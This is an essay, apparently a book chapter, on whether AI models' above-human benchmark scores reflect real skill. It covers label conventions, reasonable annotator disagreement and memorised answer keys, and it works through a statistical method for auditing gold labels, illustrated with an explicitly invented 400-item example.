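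A label depends on a practice if the right answer would change had all the annotators followed a different rule. Otherwise, it depends on a fact outside the annotators. Radiologists who agreed to call every fracture a bruise, for example, would all be wrong. When a label depends on a practice, it matters who else follows that practice. A new copy editor at a newspaper has to learn whether the paper writes "percent" or "per cent" because colleagues and readers expect consistency. A habit that only one dataset's annotators share is of little use outside that dataset's test.

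### Fractures, word senses and answer boundaries

Finding fractures on X-rays is a factual task, but the gold labels for medical images often come from experts' readings. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, point out that radiologists disagree, and that the same radiologist may judge the same image differently the second time. Suppose the radiologists at one hospital routinely pass over hairline cracks. A model trained on their labels can learn to do the same, and it will outscore a more careful reader on that hospital's images. Following this convention isn't part of the task, because the task is to find fractures, including the ones these radiologists pass over.

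Fine word senses are partly a matter of fact and partly a matter of convention. In the earlier example, the "auctioned fields" are oil fields because the companies are buying oil rights, and no agreement among lexicographers could make them farmland. But WordNet's editors chose to separate two senses of "negotiation" that Glite's coarser list does not distinguish. Anyone who works with WordNet has to learn such distinctions, so a model that knows them has a real but narrow skill. The fair human comparison for that skill is with lexicographers rather than with people who have never used WordNet.

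Hardly anyone outside SQuAD follows its convention for where an answer starts and ends. If the annotators had usually highlighted "movement of the monsoon trough" instead of "monsoon trough", the longer answer would have scored better. The points a model gains by matching this convention therefore don't measure how well it reads.

Whether following the convention is part of the task can also depend on what the labels are for. Högberg and colleagues describe a widely used mushroom dataset, based on a field guide, that classes mushrooms of unknown edibility as poisonous. If the task is to identify poisonous mushrooms, an expert who knows that one of these is harmless unfairly loses a point. But the rule is good advice for foragers, and a competent one would also follow it when deciding which mushrooms to leave alone. Nobody recorded which mushrooms were of unknown edibility, so researchers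 can't rescore their models without them.

Even measurements depend on definitions. One catalogue of craters on Mars counts an impact as fresh only if the spot was photographed before and after it, so some new craters probably count as "not fresh". In another project, a model that sorted the Martian surface into 14 terrain types was 74% accurate, and one trained on five broader types was 92% accurate. Högberg and colleagues say we can't call either set of terrain labels the right one without knowing what it is for, such as choosing where to land a rover.

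They conclude that every ground truth is a human construction. Somebody does always choose the categories, but some labels are still more conventional than others. Once somebody has defined a fresh crater, whether a particular crater meets the definition is a matter of fact.

### Disagreement that doesn't go away

A convention can settle a label only if people share it, and often they don't. In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) uses "human label variation" to mean disagreement between annotators whose labels are all plausible, as opposed to errors such as slips of attention. Plank accepts that some questions have a single right answer, such as whether an image contains a bird, but says that questions about language, such as whether a comment is toxic, often don't. In one example, somebody asks if everything is OK and gets the reply "I'm just mad at my agent", which could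 mean yes or no.

In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) tested whether such disagreement is more than noise. They took 100 sentence pairs from each of five inference datasets and had 50 crowdworkers rate each pair, using a sliding bar to show how likely the second sentence was to be true, given the first. After the researchers removed unreliable ratings, 496 pairs remained, with an average of 39 ratings each.

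If people disagreed only because of noise, the ratings for a pair should cluster around one value. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski fitted each pair's ratings with a single bell curve and with a mixture of several, then checked which fit predicted ten held-back ratings better. One curve was enough for most pairs, but for 20% of pairs a second curve accounted for more than a fifth of the ratings. The extra curves rarely made the predictions worse, so a new group of people would probably split in much the same way. In one pair, people split over whether swatting something has to be forceful.

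Raters disagreed more when they had more context. In another experiment, they compared two words, two sentences, or a full paragraph and a sentence. The variance of their ratings rose from 0.34 for words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. A measure of how much the ratings split into separate groups rose from 0.11 for words to 0.21 for sentences and stayed about the same, at 0.22, for paragraphs. Longer texts take more effort, which could explain the wider spread, but tired raters should give scattered ratings rather than form two groups. For example, people mostly agreed that boating may or may not involve picnicking. When they read about boating on a particular canal, one group decided that it ruled out picnicking, while a smaller group still thought picnicking was possible.

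The same study contains a result close to an above-human score. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski converted the new ratings into labels and compared the majority label for each pair with the dataset's original label. They also trained BERT on each dataset, leaving these pairs out. RTE2, DNC and JOCI are three other inference datasets.

| Dataset | New majority matches original label | BERT matches original label | BERT matches new majority |
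|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 79.0% | 89.0% | 83.0% |
| MultiNLI | 70.7% | 81.8% | 68.7% |
| DNC | 78.0% | 90.0% | 80.0% |
| JOCI | 65.1% | 69.8% | 58.1% |
| RTE2 | 69.0% | 46.0% | 47.0% |

On four of the five datasets, BERT predicted the original labels better than a vote among about 40 people did. Careless mistakes by the raters can't explain this, because a vote that large cancels them out. In SNLI, most training labels record what a single writer intended, and BERT had seen hundreds of thousands of other sentences written the same way, while the new raters judged each sentence as it stood. Some of the gap must also come from the sliding bar the raters answered on, which the researchers divided into equal parts to get labels. With about 100 pairs per dataset, each figure could also be off by eight or nine points. Still, BERT's accuracy on those four datasets fell by 6 to 13 points when the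 new raters' majority vote supplied the labels, as we'd expect if BERT had learned the habits behind the original labels.

BERT also gives each label a probability, which could match the share of people who choose it. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski checked this on pairs where BERT had the majority label right. The average mismatch, measured as cross-entropy, was 0.37, compared with 0.03 expected from chance alone. BERT sometimes gave one label nearly all the probability where people were divided, and its confidence depended more on the dataset than on the pair. It usually favored one label strongly on SNLI and nearly always spread the probability across labels on RTE2. So BERT had learned to predict the majority label but not how many people would disagree with it. BERT dates from 2018, and newer models may do much better.

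Chew and colleagues allow for lasting disagreement by giving each annotator a separate true label,

*μ<sub>ij</sub>* = *μ<sub>j</sub>* + *δ<sub>ij</sub>*

where *δ<sub>ij</sub>* is annotator *i*'s own stable reading of item *j*. They looked for such readings in 500 MultiNLI items that four annotators had labelled and explained in writing. Two months later, the same four people judged all the labels and explanations blind. If people disagreed only because some items are hard, approval should have depended mainly on the item. It varied slightly more with the judge (a standard deviation of 1.08 on a log-odds scale, compared with 0.97 for items), and some annotators approved of particular colleagues' work more than others did (0.48).

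Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths describe these data better than a single shared one. That is a bold conclusion to draw from only four annotators. A strict annotator and a lenient one may also read a sentence the same way and still label it differently. The agreement between particular pairs of annotators is better evidence, but as Chew and colleagues acknowledge, two people may agree because they use the same shortcut.

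### What it means to beat a divided crowd

Suppose that two thirds of people read an item one way, one third read it another way, and both readings are reasonable. If the majority's reading is the gold label, people score 67% on such items, while a model that always predicts the majority scores 100%. The model scores higher without correcting any mistakes, because it predicts what most people would say while each person reports what they took the sentence to mean.

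Many gold labels come from only five votes. Five random people would choose the minority reading 21% of the time, so the model would match 79.0% of these labels, and a person who wasn't one of the five would match 59.7%. If a fifth of the test consisted of such items and the model were no better than people on the rest, it would lead by

0.2 × (79.0 − 59.7) ≈ 3.9 points

This is nearly all of the best model's 4.1-point lead over individual annotators on SNLI. The close match is partly luck. The splits that Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found were not all two to one, two groups of annotators who gave different ratings on a sliding bar can still agree on the label, and SNLI's figure for individuals compares them with a majority that includes their own votes. But the example shows that reasonable disagreement alone could produce a lead of this size.

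Predicting the majority label is useful to an advertiser who wants to know how most people will take a slogan, but less useful for filtering toxic comments if the dissenting third are the people the comment insults. Plank recommends publishing every annotator's labels and comparing models with the whole spread. This would stop penalising reasonable minorities, but some of the spread is mistakes, and models would be rewarded for predicting those too. Plank regards separating errors from real variation as an open problem.

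### From a high score to understanding

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, borrows from linguistics the distinction between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does. Someone who accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that seems to float than at one resting on a surface. Benchmark critics usually worry about performance without competence, and Firestone thinks they neglect the possibility that a system knows more than its performance shows.

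Firestone therefore calls for "species-fair" comparisons, which put the same limits on both sides or give each a task that suits it. For example, image classifiers had to choose from a fixed list of labels when they labelled a meaningless pattern "crossword puzzle", which seemed bizarre. People who also had to choose from a fixed list agreed with the classifiers more often than chance would predict. Not knowing a label convention is a similar limit, and it can affect either side. A crowdworker may understand Quora questions well but be unable to guess which ones count as duplicates. A zero-shot model given only the names of the hate-speech categories may likewise understand the text it mislabels.

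This argument could excuse any failure, so Firestone describes cases that it doesn't excuse. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English words, so researchers taught one sign language instead, and it still didn't learn the grammar. Image networks of the time also failed to learn to tell whether two shapes were the same. People solved one such problem after six examples, but the best network was no better than chance after a million. Those networks are old, but removing a limit to see whether the failure remains is still a good method. It requires deciding what counts as a limit, though. Knowing the house style is part of a copy editor's competence, but a person can read well without knowing SQuAD's answer boundaries.

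The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell is more concerned with success that doesn't reflect understanding. Her essay *AI now beats humans at basic tasks* cites a system that recognised skin cancers partly by the rulers in the photographs, which were less common in pictures of harmless growths. Presumably doctors measure the growths that worry them. If so, the system was partly relying on their judgement, and it would lose that clue in a photograph taken at home. Mitchell suspects that large language models are even better at finding such subtle patterns.

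One reply is that people use shortcuts and learn test conventions too. *Turing tests in Chinese rooms* (2019) points out that native speakers sometimes do worse on English proficiency tests than non-native speakers who have practised for them. Native speakers can also imagine contexts that the test doesn't expect. Buckner argues in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* that critics judge machines against an inflated idea of human competence. Firestone similarly suspects that people who laugh at a machine's errors are picturing a skilled human on a good day.

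The reply is fair, but it only removes a double standard. Nobody concludes from those test results that the non-native speakers know English better. *Line Goes Up?* (Fodor, 2025) cites research in which coaching raised people's scores on parts of an IQ test but made those scores worse predictors of performance on other tasks. If coaching can do this to a person's score, training on hundreds of thousands of labelled examples can do it to a model's. Using a shortcut doesn't rule out understanding either, since models that use cues can also draw the right inference without them.

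Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, warns against the opposite mistake of understating what current models can do. In 2017, researchers showed that adding misleading text to SQuAD's passages cut the F1 score of the best model they studied from 81 to 39. By 2019, XLNet scored 69 on the same altered passages, with about half the error rate of the earlier model, but later papers still cited the old result as a weakness of current systems. In a random sample of ten language model analysis papers from a 2021 conference, Bowman found none that covered a model released after the summer of 2019.

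Tests built from items that a model got wrong can mislead in the same way. Even a perfectly careful annotator will sometimes disagree with the majority, because reasonable people differ, and would score zero on a test made only of those disagreements. Bowman proposes that anyone who reports a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best models, and whether the test was designed to make it fail.

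Bowman is cautious mainly because a company that can see its system working has little reason to trust researchers who insist that it doesn't understand language, so it may also ignore their accurate warnings about bias. Underestimating today's models also makes it harder to prepare for more powerful ones.

Fodor's own case against benchmarks shows why such a rule is useful. Fodor argues that language models lack robust competence, based partly on the failures of BERT, ChatGPT and GPT-4. Fodor also suggests that models might find the numerical answers to FrontierMath, a set of new problems by mathematicians, through "complex but superficial heuristics". It is hard to explain a computer-checked proof of VP ≠ VNP that way, though the worry was reasonable in February 2025.

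The best reply, which Bowman concedes, is that extreme scepticism is rational when impressive scores have usually led to disappointment. The proposed rule also covers only failures, because developers try to carry a model's successes, but not its failures, into the next model. But claims of success need similar details, or a reader could easily take an old label-trained model's SNLI record as evidence about AI in general.

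The computer scientist Moritz Hardt thinks benchmarks are good for ranking models. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) quotes him calling them "the mistake that made machine learning". According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), researchers now justify new methods largely by beating the best earlier score. Hardt's *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) lists as a known problem that test scores deceive us, "especially when comparing humans and machines".

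The evidence includes ImageNot, a dataset described in an essay with the same title as the book. Researchers built it from noisy web data to be as unlike ImageNet as possible in everything but size. When they trained the main kinds of model from the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Accuracy, unlike ranking, doesn't carry over even between similar datasets.

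If Hardt is right, an above-human score is one of the least reliable things to take from a benchmark, and label conventions may be part of the reason. Models trained on the same labels can all learn the same conventions, so much of the benefit cancels out when researchers compare models with each other, but not when they compare a model with people who have never seen the labels.

But rankings are reliable only if the models have had similar preparation, as they had on ImageNot. Current language models have not, and RoBERTa beats Grok 4.7 on MultiNLI but loses to it by a wide margin on Adversarial NLI. One remedy, which Hardt helped develop, is to give every model the same practice questions before the test. Even a reliable ranking has limited uses. A hospital considering whether to let an AI system read its X-rays needs to know how often the system misses a fracture that its radiologists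 would find, which a ranking of models doesn't show.

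## How would one test a particular above-human score?

To test a particular above-human score, researchers can check some of the gold labels and see who gains from the wrong ones. This takes six steps:

1. Draw a random sample of the benchmark's items.
2. Have experts answer them without seeing the key or any model's answers.
3. Where the experts reject the key, count how often the model gives that same wrong answer.
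4. Do the same for an equally skilled comparison model that did not train on these labels.
5. Score the model and people again on the sampled items, using the experts' answers.
6. Test both on new items labelled by new annotators.

Step 5 shows whether the model deserves its lead. Steps 3, 4 and 6 help explain where the lead came from.

### Hiding the key

The experts should see a question and its options but not which option is marked correct, because people who see the marked answer tend to look for reasons to accept it. When Northcutt and colleagues had experts review ImageNet labels, each expert chose between the original label, one suggested by a model, "both" and "neither". This method is quick, but it draws the experts' attention to two of the 1,000 classes.

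Guo (2026) used several safeguards in *Hard or Mislabeled?*. A volunteer judged whether the labels of 400 images from two difficult benchmarks were right, without seeing any model's output. Guo mixed in 20 repeated images to check the volunteer's consistency and 30 images with known answers to measure accuracy. He also settled the analysis before the labelling began, so he couldn't change it to suit the result.

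Reviewers also need a way to say they can't decide. Guo's volunteer called 28% of the items unclear. On one of the two benchmarks, ImageNet-A, 10% of the labels the volunteer could judge were wrong. The error rate there would be 7% if every unclear label were right and 37% if every one were wrong.

Another safeguard keeps correct answer keys from being rejected. In *From Small to Large*, Claude Opus 5.5 chose its own answer to each of 612 medical questions before rating the key, and a second reviewer then defended the key against every objection. Of the 136 objections, 125 survived. A language model is a risky reviewer because it may have seen the same key or make the same mistakes as the model under test.

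### An invented audit of 400 items

Suppose a model scores 93% on a four-option test and people score 90%. (All the numbers here are invented.) Experts review 400 random items and find that the answer key is wrong for 32 of them. The model, a comparison model and people have all answered these items.

| | Items | Model | Comparison model | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers where the key is sound | 368 | 352 | 350 | 356 |
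| Matches with a wrong key | 32 | 20 | 6 | 4 |
| **Score against the key** | 400 | 93% | 89% | 90% |
| **Accuracy on the sound items** | 368 | 95.7% | 95.1% | 96.7% |

The model matches the answer key on 12 more items than people do, a lead of 3 points. It has 16 more matches than people on items with wrong keys and 4 fewer on items with correct keys, so the wrong keys account for more than its whole lead.

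The model repeats 20 of the 32 wrong keys, a wrong-key agreement of 62.5%. The comparison model is about as accurate on the sound items but repeats only 6 of the wrong keys. If these keys were just tempting mistakes, the comparison model should have repeated about as many as the model did. The model's 14 extra matches add 3.5 points to its score, and learned conventions or memorised answers are the most likely explanation for them.

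The simplest way to rescore is to leave out the 32 bad items. Researchers can also keep them and grade against the experts' answers. The model could then score at most 91%, because it gave the old wrong answer on 20 of those items, while people could score up to 96%.

When a benchmark is relabeled, the test must score models against the new labels alone. Guo rescored the best of 103 image models on part of ImageNet-Hard. Its accuracy rose from 62.5% to 70.5% when the new labels were added to the old ones. When only the new labels counted, on the images that had one, its accuracy rose from 64.3% to 65.3%, because 26% of the answers previously marked wrong were now marked right, while 13% of those previously marked right were now marked wrong.

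### How sure can we be?

The 32 wrong keys are a sample of all the wrong keys in the benchmark, so the model's true rate of repeating them could be higher or lower than 62.5%. The Wilson interval is a good way to express this uncertainty when the counts are small. For *k* matches out of *n*, the 95% interval is

[*k* + *z*²/2 ± *z* √(*k*(*n* − *k*)/*n* + *z*²/4)] / (*n* + *z*²), with *z* = 1.96

For the model, this is (21.9 ± 5.7) / 35.8, or about 45% to 77%. The interval is 9% to 35% for the comparison model and 5% to 28% for people. The model's interval doesn't overlap either of the others, so its higher rate is unlikely to be due to chance.

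Comparing scores on the same items requires a paired test, which looks at each item separately. Items that both sides get right, or both get wrong, say nothing about which side is better. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses McNemar's test, which counts only the items on which the two sides differ. If the first side alone is right on *b* items and the second alone on *c*, the statistic is

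(|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*)

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. When fewer than 25 items differ, *MRI-Eval* (2026) uses an exact version, which works out how often fair coin tosses would split so unevenly.

In the example, the model matches the key on 372 items and people match it on 360, but whether these scores are clearly different depends on the individual answers. If their mistakes overlap as much as possible, the model alone matches the key on 16 items and people alone on 4. Equally good test-takers would have only about a 1% chance of differing this much. If their mistakes overlap as little as possible, the counts are 32 and 20, and that chance rises to about 13%.

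People lead the model by four items on the sound items, but chance would produce a gap that large at least 12% of the time, so the reversal is not statistically clear. The audit does rule out a 3-point lead for the model on these items, because even the widest paired interval puts the model between 3.9 points behind people and 1.7 points ahead. The evidence therefore supports saying that the model's lead came from wrong keys, but not that people are better at the task.

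Small gaps between scores are hard to detect even on large benchmarks. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) examined the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions. For four of the nine pairs of adjacently ranked models, the benchmark had too few questions to reliably detect a gap of the observed size. Allowing for similarities between questions on the same subject raised the number of such pairs to six.

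### When only 2% of the keys are wrong

Wrong-key agreement depends only on the items with wrong keys, so an audit of a cleaner benchmark has to be larger. If 2% of keys are wrong, 400 items will contain about eight wrong keys. A model that repeats five of them has the same 62.5% agreement as before, but the interval is now 31% to 86%.

| Share of keys that are wrong | Wrong keys in 400 items | Items needed to find 32 | Items needed for an interval of about ±10 points |
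|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 32 | 400 | 1,200 |
| 3.3% | 13 | 970 | 2,900 |
| 2% | 8 | 1,600 | 4,800 |

The 3.3% is Northcutt and colleagues' average estimate for ten widely used datasets. The number of wrong keys varies between samples, so an unlucky sample of 1,600 items could easily contain only 25. Auditors who want a 90% chance of finding at least 32 would need to review about 2,000 items.

Fewer items may be enough to show that two models differ. Kotawala gives a standard formula for the number needed to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the 5% level. Applied to wrong keys, it is

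*N* = 7.85 × [*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>) − 2*ρ*√(*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)*p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>))] / (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>)²

Here *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the two models' rates of repeating wrong keys, and *ρ* is the correlation between them across items. If *ρ* is zero, distinguishing 62.5% from 19% takes roughly 16 wrong keys, or 800 items when 2% of keys are wrong. Distinguishing 40% from 25% takes about 150 wrong keys, or 7,500 items, which is more than many benchmarks have.

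The exact agreement rate often doesn't matter on a benchmark with few wrong keys. If 2% of keys are wrong, a model that repeats all of them gains at most 2 points over people who repeat none, so wrong keys can't explain a 3-point lead. An audit of about 1,200 items that found 2% wrong would be enough to show this, because the upper end of its confidence interval would be just under 3%.

Directing reviewers to the most informative items can also reduce the number of reviews needed. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (Lin, Krever and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of estimating a mislabelling rate to within 2 percentage points, using 33,403 wildlife records from Kenya. A method that makes almost no assumptions needed 4,154 expert reviews, a common approximation needed 1,481, and the paper's own method typically needed 603. The paper's method samples more heavily from groups of records where errors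 seem likely, then weights the results so that these groups don't count for too much.

Their intervals also remain valid if the auditors stop early, unlike ordinary intervals, which become invalid when auditors check the result after every item and can stop when it happens to look interesting. The savings apply to estimating the overall error rate, but auditors still have to find enough errors to measure how often a model repeats them.

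### Correcting for the reviewers' own mistakes

Experts miss some wrong keys and reject some right ones. Suppose that they catch a share *h* of wrong keys and mistakenly reject a share *v* of right ones. If *e* is the true share of wrong keys, the share they reject is

*r* = *he* + *v*(1 − *e*)

and solving for *e* gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator,

*e* = (*r* − *v*) / (*h* − *v*)

Items with known answers, like the 30 that Guo mixed in, can be used to estimate *h* and *v*. In the invented audit, the reviewers rejected 8% of keys. If they catch 80% of wrong keys and reject 1% of right ones, the corrected share of wrong keys is (0.08 − 0.01) / (0.80 − 0.01), or 8.9%, which is about 35 of the 400 keys rather than 32.

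This also changes the wrong-key agreement. About 28 of the 32 rejected keys would really be wrong and 4 would be right, while another 7 wrong keys would remain among the "sound" items. The model probably matched nearly all of the four right keys by answering correctly. Its true wrong-key agreement would then be between about 47% and 67%, depending on how many of the seven missed keys it matched. It may well have matched most of them, since a wrong answer that convinces experts is likely to be the model's answer too.

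Mistaken rejections distort the result much more when few keys are wrong. If the same reviewers checked a benchmark with 2% wrong keys, 38% of the keys they rejected would be right. A model that is right 95% of the time and never repeats a wrong key would still match about 36% of the rejected keys, and all of this apparent wrong-key agreement would come from the reviewers' mistakes. This is a good reason to have a second reviewer defend each key, and to compare the model with another model on the same items, since the mistakes raise both models' rates.

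The correction can be large. Guo's volunteer rejected 41% of the labels on ImageNet-Hard images that came from sources other than ImageNet, but had missed 4 of the 14 wrong labels among the known items the volunteer decided. Correcting for missed errors raises the figure to 57%. The interval is wide, from 40% to 90%, because 14 items are too few to measure precisely how often a reviewer misses errors. *SALUS* (2026), an automated checker for benchmarks that test models on turning questions into database queries, instead used random samples of 200 hand-checked tasks. Its corrected estimate for one benchmark, Spider, was 27%, with an interval from 21% to 33%.

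The estimator fails when reviewers reject right and wrong keys equally often, because *h* − *v* is then zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the estimator becomes unstable when this difference is small. This happened when Guo used two language models to judge ImageNet-A. They jointly rejected only 1 of the 14 labels the volunteer considered wrong, and the correction produced an estimate of 43%, compared with 10% from the volunteer's direct count.

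An accurate interval must account for the uncertainty in *h* and *v*. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that several common methods treat these rates as known, while the original Rogan–Gladen interval accounts for their uncertainty but performs poorly. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) offers an interval that accounts for it and a way to choose the known items to make the interval as short as possible.

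### Why disputed keys aren't enough

Reviewing only the labels that differ from the models' answers finds errors quickly but misses the wrong labels that the models repeat. Among ImageNet images on which all 66 of Guo's label-trained classifiers were marked wrong, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11% of all images. But this selection excludes every wrong label that even one classifier repeated.

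Less extreme filters have the same problem. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of models' statistical reasoning, checked an exam answer key only when no more than one model agreed with it. It found two errors, but would have missed any wrong key that two or more models agreed with. When Northcutt and colleagues' experts also reviewed ImageNet labels that their software had not flagged, the estimated error rate rose from 6% to about 20%. A filter that flagged MMLU questions only when all 12 models disagreed with the key also missed most of the known errors.

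Open-ended answers raise a similar issue. *The Shared Word* (2026), which tests models on Dutch word puzzles, found that checking the answers marked wrong for only a few models was unfair to the others. There were too many such answers to check them all (18,866 different ones), so the researchers reviewed every answer that appeared at least six times, added the correct ones to the key, and rescored all systems. This is fairer, but an unusual right answer that only one person gave may still count as wrong.

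Auditors can focus on suspicious items if they also sample the rest. Suppose a benchmark has 10,000 items. The tested model rejects 700 keys, the comparison model rejects another 600, and both match the other 8,700. Auditors could check half of the first two groups and one in twenty of the third, or 1,085 items. Each wrong key they find in the first two groups then counts as 2 in the estimated total, and each one in the third counts as 20. The second group is especially useful because it contains the wrong keys that only the tested model repeated. Auditors also need to sample the third group because it contains the errors that both models share with the key, but each wrong key they find there changes the estimate a great deal.

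### Natural mistakes and exposed models

A model may give the same wrong answer as the answer key without having learned anything from the key. Chew and colleagues give the example of a claim that a recent study proves coffee cures depression. The right label is "false", but an annotator or a model might reasonably choose "unverifiable". The comparison model in step 4 shows how often such matches occur, but only if it is prone to the same mistakes.

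Capable models often make the same mistakes as each other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined more than 350 models and found that, on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. A weak comparison model would therefore make different mistakes from the model under test, and natural mistakes would look like ones learned from the training labels.

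Copying errors like those in MMLU allow a test that hardly depends on the comparison model, because the answer listed by mistake is no more tempting than any other wrong option. A model that is right 95% of the time should choose it on only about 2% of such items. If the model gives the mistaken answer on five out of ten, it has almost certainly memorised the answers.

Finding a comparison model that hasn't seen the labels is harder. For a label-trained model, researchers can train a second copy on labels from other annotators, as Philippov and colleagues did in effect when they relabelled the training data for word senses. Doing this for a large language model would be expensive, and its training data may include any public answer key. A model released before the benchmark won't have seen the labels, but it is usually weaker.

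Tests for memorisation can't rule out that a model saw the benchmark in training. *MedicalAgentsBench for Complex Medical Reasoning* (2025) used a detector that compares a model's continuation of a question with the real text. It notes that a close match strongly suggests exposure, but the lack of one doesn't guarantee clean data. The tests by Reddy M and Karmakar can wrongly indicate memorisation, because a model can pass them by guessing predictable words.

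If both models were trained on the key, both may repeat its errors, and the gap between them will understate how much the tested model gained from it. In the invented audit, the comparison model's six matches could be natural mistakes or leaked answers. A large gap is therefore good evidence that the tested model learned from the key, but a small gap doesn't rule this out.

### New items from new annotators

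Testing the model on new items rules out leaked answers. The annotators who label these items should see only the task description, because the old examples or guidelines could pass on the old conventions. Researchers should include items on which a suspected convention gives the wrong answer. A model that learned the convention will get these wrong, while a model that only memorised the old answers should do no worse on them than its general skill would suggest.

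The table shows the likeliest explanation for each combination of results, assuming that the new items are about as hard as the old ones.

| Lead after rescoring | Wrong-key agreement | New items | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remains | Close to the comparison model's | Lead remains | The model is better at the task than these people |
| Disappears | Much higher | Model makes the errors the convention predicts | Learned convention |
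| Disappears | Much higher | Model doesn't make those errors | Memorised answers |
| Disappears | Close to the comparison model's | Both models make the same errors | Natural mistakes, or a convention both models learned |
| Remains | Close to the comparison model's | Lead disappears | Cues in the old items, or memorised right answers |

A partial-input test can help with the last row, because it shows whether the old items contained cues. A lead in the first row may still come from a poor human baseline.

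By Kotawala's formula, detecting a model's 3-point lead over people (93% to 90%) takes about 1,350 new items if the model's mistakes and people's mistakes are unrelated, or about 950 if they have a correlation of 0.3. Detecting the 1.1-point difference on the sound items in the invented audit would take between 3,400 and 4,900 new items.
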